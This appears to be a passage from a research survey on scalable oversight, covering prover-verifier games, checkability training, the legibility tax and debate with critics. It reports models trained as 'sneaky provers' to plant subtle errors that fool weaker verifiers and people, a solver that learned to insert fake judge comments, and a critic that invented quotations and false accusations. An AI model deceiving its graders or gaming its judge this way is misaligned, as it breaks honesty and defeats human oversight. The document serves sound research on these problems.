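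Training a sneaky prover is also risky. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that games of this kind train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem about their version of the game. For the theorem, the verifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and its loss is its average error on the solutions the provers write, half from each role. The loss is zero only if every right solution scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0. The prover's reward has to meet two conditions:

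- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover belong to an equilibrium led by the verifier if and only if they are complete and sound. Completeness here includes being right on every problem.

One direction of the proof starts with a complete and sound pair. The helpful prover is always right and always scores 1, so it can't score higher. The sneaky prover scores 0 with any wrong solution, and a right solution wouldn't fit its role, so it can't raise its score either. The verifier can't improve because its loss is already zero.

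Conversely, the verifier at any equilibrium is complete and sound. It moves first and could have picked a strategy with zero loss, so its loss must be zero. The helpful prover must be right on every problem, because otherwise it could get a higher reward by switching to a right answer. Its solutions must all score 1, because otherwise the verifier's loss would be above zero, so the verifier is complete. If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover couldn't already be using it, because the verifier's loss would then be above zero. But the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to it, which is impossible at an equilibrium. Therefore no wrong solution scores above 0, and the verifier is sound.

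The signed reward breaks the first condition because the tidy 96 can get a higher reward than the bare 100 in the helpful role. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the signed reward, which worked best. The gated reward meets the conditions, except that its scores have a different range.

### When neither player is perfect

The proof of soundness assumes that the sneaky prover can write any solution. A real model may never find a solution that would fool the verifier, so training can converge while the verifier still has that weakness. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice, and add that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently.

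The proof also needs a verifier that can reach zero loss. Kim and Lee, whose proof is similar, point out that one exists, namely a perfect classifier. But a perfect classifier doesn't need legible answers. It would accept the bare 100 and reject the bare 96, so a prover that wrote only numbers could satisfy the theorem.

The argument also works under the weaker assumption, made by Anil and colleagues, that the verifier has some complete and sound strategy within its reach. For greatest common divisors, that strategy could be a program that checks certificates and rejects any answer without one. The helpful prover would then have to write certificates, and the theorem would require something close to legibility.

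Wäldchen and colleagues object that many classification tasks have no perfectly complete and sound strategy when certificate size is limited. Hammond and Adam-Day say that requiring zero soundness error severely limits Anil and colleagues' theorem, because it restricts the game to questions whose yes answers have a certificate that a verifier can check quickly. They argue that if the verifier is allowed some mistakes, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They call a system valid if the verifier's highest rates of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones add up to less than 100%.

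The main difficulty is that training on average error can favour a verifier that a prover can reliably fool on rare problems. In an invented example, half of all solutions are wrong, and a limited verifier can follow one of two rules. Rule A makes no mistakes on 99% of problems but accepts every wrong solution to the other 1%. Rule B accepts all right solutions and 40% of wrong ones on every problem. Training favours rule A because it misjudges only 0.5% of solutions, while rule B misjudges 20%. But a prover can fool a verifier using rule A every time on that 1% of problems, so only rule B is valid.

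Hammond and Adam-Day prove that scoring the game on each player's worst problem instead of the average restores the link between equilibrium and validity. But the worst problem may not be in the training data, and they acknowledge that their experiments didn't use the more advanced training methods that the theory suggests. They also let the verifier ask the prover questions instead of reading a single message. When GPT-4o mini had to decide whether programs contained planted bugs, questioning a GPT-4o prover raised its accuracy by about 11% over training alone.

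Without perfect players, developers have to rely on measured error rates. Kirchner and colleagues require only that the verifier accept most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and few of the wrong ones that a limited amount of adversarial training can find. They count only attacks by models of the same family as the helpful prover, so the test doesn't cover a stronger model from another developer. Wäldchen and colleagues show that measured rates can still support a guarantee. For their picture classifiers, they can use Arthur's completeness and soundness on test data to calculate a minimum for how informative Merlin's pieces are, but they also have to make an assumption about Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. Measured rates wouldn't qualify a model as a checker in the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, because training against a few provers doesn't limit the model's false acceptances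 against all of them.

A verifier may also know too little. *Trust but Verify* reports that a model verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Kirchner and colleagues had problems with verifiers both smaller and larger than their main one, which had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a small model can't check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

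## What checkability training does to right and wrong answers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues ran the fullest test of checkability training so far, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. Nobody seems to have repeated it with human graders, so a lot depends on its design.

### Right answers that people couldn't follow

For comparison, the researchers trained one prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. Eventually accuracy dropped sharply because solutions were reaching the maximum length.

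To measure legibility, the researchers hired 75 contractors to decide whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each one and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They worked for no more than four hours each, which limited the effects of practice and fatigue, and never learned whether their verdicts were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

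Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so one who accepted everything would be 50% accurate at every stage, rather than seeming more accurate as the prover improved. The balance also makes discrimination equal to twice the accuracy minus 100%. If contractors misjudged 15% of the starting model's solutions and 30% of the trained prover's, for example, their discrimination would fall from 70 points to 40.

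According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones. They also took longer to judge the highly optimized solutions correctly.

The drop was largest on problems that the prover couldn't solve reliably, and part of it may come from the choice of problems. The researchers left out any problem on which a prover's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round. A strong prover is always right on the easy problems, so more of its remaining problems are hard, and people probably find those harder to judge. The choice of problems can't explain the whole drop, because the prover from checkability training was also stronger than the starting model, and people could still judge its work.

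### Solutions from the helpful prover

Over the rounds of checkability training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. The contractors' improvement is the main finding in favor of the method. It surprised Kirchner and colleagues because the training used no human judgments. Instead of a human reader, it used a model with a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

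The contractors' accuracy rose over the rounds, but by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions only about as well as the starting model's. The solutions from early rounds must therefore have been harder to judge than the starting model's. Checkability training let the prover become more accurate without the usual loss of legibility, but it didn't make the prover more legible than it was at the start.

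OpenAI's sample solutions to the problem about the age of Shawna's father fit this interpretation. The starting model gave Shawna's age and then her father's, in two lines. After five rounds, the helpful prover also stated Aliya's age, which the question supplies, and announced each calculation before doing it. A reader can now trace every number to its source. But the two multiplications were already easy to check, and the longer version takes more of the reader's 45 seconds.

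The contractors' accuracy combines right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether they accepted more right ones or caught more wrong ones. They also never judged the answers without the written steps. Many adults can solve a grade-school problem in 45 seconds, so some of that accuracy may not have come from reading the steps. A measure such as v_bal, which starts from the grader's verdict on the bare answer, would better show how much the steps contributed.

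### A model trained to mislead

The sneaky prover improved as well. Early on, it could fool the verifier with nonsense. One problem asks how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after Alex sells 60% of them. A high-scoring solution from round 1 discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", speculates about pressure from relatives and never reaches the correct answer, 48. Few people would have accepted it, so a solution that convinces a small model won't always persuade a human reader.

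A solution from round 3 is much more convincing. Tom and Jerry are splitting the cost of painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover adds up the rooms correctly, explains why they have to buy whole gallons and divides the bill in two. Its only mistake is writing that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it has them buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Anyone with a calculator would catch the error, but a reader in a hurry may well skip the division because everything around it makes sense.

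To see whether this was a trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. So the later solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could find, but more of the text around it was sound. Progress was uneven. In another high-scoring solution from round 3, November has 11 days and 70 ÷ 75 is 16.67.

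The evidence that people also found the later errors harder to spot is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high but fell from round to round. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later judgments. The abstract reports the drop in accuracy without that warning.

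Practice is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions, since it should have made people better at catching errors. Fatigue is more plausible, but the same people also judged solutions from a prover rewarded only for being convincing, again working through the rounds in order, and their accuracy on those didn't change significantly over three rounds. Fatigue should have lowered their accuracy there too, unless those solutions were becoming easier to judge. With only 10 people, though, a real change could easily have gone undetected. The fall on sneaky solutions is probably real, but its size is unknown, and it is less certain than the result for the helpful prover.

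Even without the pilot, the main run supports the claim that training produced a capable persuader. Each round ended only when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high with the current verifier, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones. Prompting alone may produce a much weaker persuader. When Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers, a second model acting as verifier rejected most of those defenses in two tests. The tasks and verifiers are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer who tests a grader only against models prompted to lie could badly underestimate how well a trained model can deceive it.

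A single model plays both roles, so a developer who released the helpful prover would also release the sneaky one. Training two separate models would avoid this and might also improve accuracy. The helpful prover tended to get worse toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because it shared parameters with the sneaky role.

### Telling the provers apart by style

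The verifier became harder to fool, including by attacks it hadn't trained on. The researchers trained separate provers to be only sneaky, never helpful, under each of their three rewards and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. That number generally rose with each round. They also gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and had it pick the best. Later verifiers picked a right solution more often, even when there were many wrong ones.

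But a verifier can improve on some tests without learning any mathematics if it learns to recognize each role's style. After the first round, part of its training data comes from provers in the helpful or sneaky role. Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are right and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong. A verifier that judged solutions only by whether they had the helpful style would be 95% accurate on an even mix of the two, but it would also accept every wrong solution written in that style.

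Kirchner and colleagues found that this shortcut was available at first. Every 400 training steps, they trained a very small classifier to predict which role had written a solution. Its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last. The early verifiers could therefore have been learning style, while the later ones had to rely on something else. A larger classifier might still have found a difference in the last round.

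The same result is less reassuring for readers. If solutions from the two roles look alike on the surface, a reader can no longer recognize a wrong one by how it sounds. The training removes useful cues along with misleading ones, so a grader who can't follow the mathematics has less evidence to judge by than before.

A prover can also make the verifier's job easier by writing worse solutions. In *$V_1$* (2026), a single model both writes solutions and learns to score them, and it is rewarded when its score is close to the truth. If it trains on pairs of wrong solutions, it may start to produce empty or trivially wrong ones, because those are the easiest to score correctly. The remedy is to train the scoring only on pairs that contain at least one right solution. Any method that rewards ease of judgment needs a similar rule.

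### Rewarding convincingness alone

Kirchner and colleagues ran one version without roles, rewarding the prover only for being convincing. This version resembles ordinary training against a reward model. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added equal numbers of its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data.

Accuracy took longer to collapse in later rounds for most verifiers, so retraining on the prover's own mistakes made them more robust. But when the researchers attacked these verifiers with provers trained on the other two rewards, robustness improved over the rounds only some of the time.

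People weren't significantly better at judging the resulting solutions after three rounds. This result comes from the same 10-person pilot, so it can't rule out an improvement. Still, the contrast with the main experiment makes sense, because without roles the answer key no longer determines which solutions the prover should make convincing. A verifier can evidently become harder to fool without the answers it grades becoming easier for people to check.

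Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, had some success with only the adversarial half of the game. Their verifier is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. A second model alters a correct step to try to make it wrong. Its reward is 1 if the step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution.

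The researchers then used the verifier to guide other models through new problems. On average, those models solved 3.4 percentage points more problems than they did with the best rival process reward model. (A simple average of the published scores on five mathematics tests gives a smaller gain of about 2 to 3 points for each of four models.) On the test closest to the training problems, the method was no better than its strongest rival for any of the four, so the whole gain came from less familiar material, including science. Training against a model that invents deceptive errors seems to help a verifier with errors it hasn't seen. But the experiment had no helpful prover, and the researchers didn't measure whether solutions became easier to check.

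### The legibility tax

Checkability training raised accuracy less than training on correctness alone. The helpful prover reached about 60% on grade-school problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the gain from training on correctness, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

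The tax would have been smaller if the researchers had stopped the correctness training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow. They didn't, because they knew of no principled way to choose that point. They also suspect that the tax arises partly because their setup used a single text as both the prover's working and its explanation. A model that is still searching for an answer may need to try things that only confuse a reader.

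Roytburg and colleagues found a similar tension among models that nobody had trained for legibility. More accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker readers. The researchers also tested how well a small monitor flagged wrong reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems that most models got wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and missed errors, the monitor scored 0.63 on the smaller model's reasoning and 0.47 on the larger one's. It scored 0.83 when the researchers planted errors in the larger model's reasoning, so planted errors seem to be a poor guide to how hard a strong model's own mistakes are to catch. However, the two kinds of error come from problems of different difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

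### Leaving the answer to another model

If the tax comes from requiring one text to be both correct and checkable, the obvious remedy is to write two texts. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this in 2024, and Kim and Lee built it. Kim and Lee train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong one.

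Kim and Lee used small, older models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. As a joint baseline, they also trained a single prover to be both correct and checkable, similar to the 2024 experiment. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
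| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Joint baseline | 22.3% |

The baseline partly replicates the original finding, but with a much larger loss of accuracy. It made only about a quarter of the solver's gain, and its accuracy fell late in each round, as the 2024 prover's had. Kim and Lee changed several details, including the algorithm and the verifier's loss, and gave the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training. They also acknowledge that their baseline could not reason before writing its proof, which could account for much of the lost accuracy. The difference between 22.3% and 56.9% therefore overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs.

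Translation could hardly have lowered accuracy, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time, and copying a number from the prompt is easy even for a weak model. Whether the new text helps a grader is a harder question, and Kim and Lee offer only examples, with no human test.

One of those examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question is how many it lends in total. The correct answer is 168. Before checkability training, the translator's version was wordy but included the line 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it includes 42 and 126 but gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Apart from minor wording, the texts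 differ only in their last line, and the wrong answer follows more naturally from the steps before it. To tell them apart, a grader has to go back to the question and notice the words "in total". Kim and Lee observe that the translations generally became shorter and better organized, but this one lost the addition that a grader needed.

### When the solver is wrong

When a solver is right 57% of the time, the faithful translator also rewrites the 43% of answers that are wrong, because it is faithful to the solver whether or not the solver is right. Kim and Lee state in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators are trying to trick the verifier.

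In theory this does no harm, because at the game's equilibrium the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however well the translator presents it. With an imperfect verifier, the outcome depends on what the reward encourages. For each solver's answer, the faithful translator makes four attempts. Let v′ be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's verifier score exceeds the average of the four. The table below shows the rewards for four invented values of v′ and, in the last row, for an attempt that changes the answer, even to correct it.

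| Attempt | v′ | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Keeps the answer | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Keeps the answer | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer | −1.2 | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | Any | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, every reward is negative. But the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group, so the attempt with the least negative reward still becomes more likely, and that attempt defends the wrong answer slightly more convincingly than average. The minus sign in the top row is meant to discourage very persuasive errors, and to some extent it does.

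Under Kim and Lee's reward, a convincing defense of a wrong answer always earns more than an unconvincing one. The scores in each group of four have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so none can be larger than √3, or about 1.73. The most convincing defense of a wrong answer therefore never earns less than −1.73, while an unconvincing one always earns −2. In the reward that Kirchner and colleagues used, the flat penalty was −1 and the scores had no fixed spread, so a very persuasive error could earn less than an unconvincing one.

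The faithful translator's prompt also leaves out the correct answer, so the translator can't check the solver's answer against it. If the translator can't detect the solver's mistakes, and the solver is right on a share p of the problems, an above-average attempt earns (2p − 1)v′ on average. With p at 57%, that is 0.14v′, so training rewards the translator for being as convincing as possible every time. The incentive was probably stronger in practice, because the solver had already trained on the translator's training problems and probably did better on them than on the test.

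A translator that noticed a mistake would have no good way to report it. Suppose the solver gives the price of the jacket as 96. Changing the answer to 100 earns −2, even though 100 is right. Keeping 96 and showing that it fails the check also earns −2 if the failed check brings the verifier's score below the group's average. The translator does best by writing a tidy defense of 96.

Training can also reward a model for admitting errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that is trained against a verifier to write mathematical proofs. When the model had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, and it was less rigorous than the separate verifier. The developers then had it follow each proof with an analysis of its own work, and rewarded honestly admitting errors more than falsely claiming success. The surest way to earn a high reward was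 to find and fix the errors before finishing. Under a rule like that, a model that couldn't find a better answer than 96 would do better to point out that 20% off 96 leaves 76.80 than to leave the problem for the grader to find.

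## Whether an opposing critic makes convincing answers more truthful

Checkability training needs an answer key, which many tasks lack. Debate is a proposal for training without one. A second model argues against the policy's answer, and the judge reads both sides before scoring the answer. Proponents hope the opponent will expose tricks such as the boast of retail experience, making a correct answer the surest way to convince the judge.

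### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They call the claim empirical because it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

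One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how it could hold. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The rules require the debater to split the claim into counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of the debater's two numbers must be false if they add up to 26. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the debater splits that half, and so on. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, perhaps whether 91 is prime. The judge only has to check a few sums and divide 91 by 7. A false count for the first trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

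Irving and colleagues make the general point using complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP by checking finished answers. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. PSPACE includes, for example, perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

In real debates, the opponent must also be able to find the false half. That search fails when arguments are obfuscated, the problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve. The debaters must be about equally strong, and the judge must decide the final dispute on its merits, even when the true answer contradicts what the judge already believes. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind when the debate ends, the last speaker wins. Training also never reaches perfect play, and Irving and colleagues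 only hope that nearly perfect play is honest too.

In their game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most later experiments dropped this rule.

### Debates about a hidden story

The best-known early evidence comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a science fiction story that the judge, a person or another model, couldn't see. For comparison, a lone consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

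| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive by having each model write several versions and using the one most likely to win the judge's approval. Model judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent. Selection helped debaters more when they had the right answer, but helped consultants more when they had the wrong one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges also became more accurate when researchers trained models to win debates, but reports no such relationship for models trained as consultants.

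These results are hard to apply to graded answers because the judges could not read the story. A judge who lacks the text benefits just from seeing extracts, and the debaters had a tool that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Judge models were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Much of the benefit therefore came from the quotations, while the debaters' own prose tended to help whoever was defending the wrong answer.

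### Training with a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent the decline they saw in a policy trained alone against a judge. They used competition-style mathematics problems and hid only the models' private reasoning from the judge. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

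One policy learned to act as both solver and critic, writing a solution and then a critique of it. The judge read both and voted on the final answer. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r, so the critic gained from every rejection, even when the answer was right.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. It is closely related to discrimination. If a is the solver's accuracy and q is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, then

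MCC = discrimination × √[a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))].

For example, suppose a solver is right 75% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The MCC is 0.60. If the judge starts accepting 98% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones, the MCC drops to about 0.32.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With one, it stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems also differed:

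| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on the answer key. That gain is only two points, and the published statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important result is that after performance peaked, the solver trained alone got worse, while the one trained with a critic stayed near its best. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when performance peaks and so can't stop training there.

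The solver trained alone learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such impersonation, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. Kenton and colleagues also tried to make solutions more legible by requiring short numbered steps. With this requirement, accuracy peaked lower than it did for the ordinary lone solver and then fell faster.

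The judge saw the critique when it gave the verdicts behind these MCC figures, so the figures don't show that the critic made the solver's answers easier to check. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that a deployed model would keep only the solver's first answer and drop the critic. A user would have to judge that answer without the critique, and the MCC figures don't cover that case.

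### A critic that wrote too much

All the successful runs limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. The solver's accuracy collapsed. A solver that loses no matter what it writes gets no information about which of its solutions are right.

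They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and the critic stopped dominating. The solver's solutions had no word limit. Khan and colleagues had limited their debaters to 150 words per argument for a similar reason, after finding that longer arguments won more often.

A word limit restricts explanation as well as padding. In the jacket problem, though, a good critique of the wrong answer, 96, is very short: "20% off 96 leaves 76.80, not 80." A dishonest attack on the right answer, 100, might need several hundred words of quibbles about tax and rounding to wear the judge down, so a limit would block it without affecting the good critique.

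But an error in a long competition solution may take more than 150 words to explain. The critic may have to identify the faulty step, state the hidden assumption, give a case where it fails and show that the final answer changes. With less room, it may write only "Step 14 is invalid and the answer is wrong", which a bluffing critic could write about a perfect solution. The word limit removes padding, but it can also make an honest critique less legible by cutting the details a bluffer couldn't supply. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and call for better ways to balance the game.

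Nobody knows how much useful explanation the limit removed. Runs with 50-word and 150-word limits reached similar peak accuracy, perhaps because 50 words were enough to explain most errors in these problems or because the judge couldn't use longer explanations. At 150 words the critic also became more aggressive, using some of the extra room for bold type and emphatic language. A better rule would forbid tactics that work as well against right answers as against wrong ones, but developers can't measure that without an answer key.

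Telling the critic to be honest didn't solve the problem. One prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, because doing so reduced its reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, even though the solver also started using capital letters and making accusations.

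A critic may recognize whether a solution is right but still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to train only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

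### When the judge trusts the critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, using a weaker judge. In that project, the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

A solver can keep improving while the judge's verdicts get worse, as long as the judge accepts right solutions a little more often than wrong ones. In an invented example, a solver is right 80% of the time, and the judge at first accepts 70% of its right solutions and 50% of its wrong ones, so 66% of the verdicts are correct. Then the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting most solutions. The judge now accepts only 12% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and only 29% of its verdicts are correct. But an algorithm like GRPO measures rewards relative to their spread, and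 on that scale the average advantage of a right solution over a wrong one has fallen only from 0.42 to 0.33. If the critic wins every time, as it nearly did in the runs without a word limit, the advantage disappears.

The projects' starting points also differed. According to Kenton and colleagues, the other project's policy had already largely mastered its easier problems, and they think this is why its developers limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the policy learning to use an ability it already had. With an unreliable judge, it is probably easier to bring out an existing ability than to teach a new one. The two projects largely agree about the critic's behavior, as Kenton and colleagues also expect a trained critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

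Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair acted as solver and critic, and the weaker one as judge. The critic could agree with the solution. A critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two, compared with a solver that defended its own answer unopposed.

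In the three successful pairs, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and its presence seemed to make the judge check less. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge from OpenAI's gpt-oss family did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one, where it summarized the critique instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability.

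Where a critic helped, it mostly helped the judge reject wrong answers. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on programming problems. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on right and on wrong solutions, rose by 14.3 points, so discrimination, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions, rose by 28.6. Since about 74% of the solutions were right, these figures imply that the judge accepted wrong solutions about 28 points less often and right ones about as often as before. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the benefit on the researchers' main measure, though.

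The follow-up also found that the same Qwen judge did much worse when the critic was wrong. Its recall, a measure of how many cases a judge identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

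Accepting the critic's verdict without checking it does little harm when the critic is usually right and has no incentive to mislead. It becomes dangerous when training rewards the critic for every rejection, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. This difference in incentives explains much of the disagreement between the studies. One reader objected that a critic who may agree is part of a more elaborate grader rather than an opponent, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial. A judge that commits to its own answer first, like the one Zhou tested, would be harder for the critic to sway, but it would have to be able to solve the problem.

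It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions against the judge alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic largely prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Both results could be right. Training can teach a policy a trick that works on every problem, and a frozen critic never learns to counter it. Selecting among a few dozen solutions to one problem can't teach the policy such a trick.

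### Human judges and cooperative experts

Debate may help human judges more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements with no hidden text. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

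Guessing would give 50%, so the people who read a debate still did only slightly better than chance. They started below chance partly because the researchers chose the topics and judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. The percentages for debate would fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed their verdicts in a group, those in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong position may sometimes be more persuasive.

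Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the problem is debate's competitive format, because it rewards persuasion. They instead have two strong models that disagree look for the source of their disagreement. Either model may adopt the other's answer, and the judge sees the result. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

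That is a larger improvement than most debate experiments have found, but Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason honestly, which a policy trained on a judge's score may not do. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected rewarding both debaters for honesty, because without an independent definition of honesty, both could agree on the same lie. If both models earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they could agree on 96, and neither would gain any reward by pointing out that 20% off 96 is 76.80.
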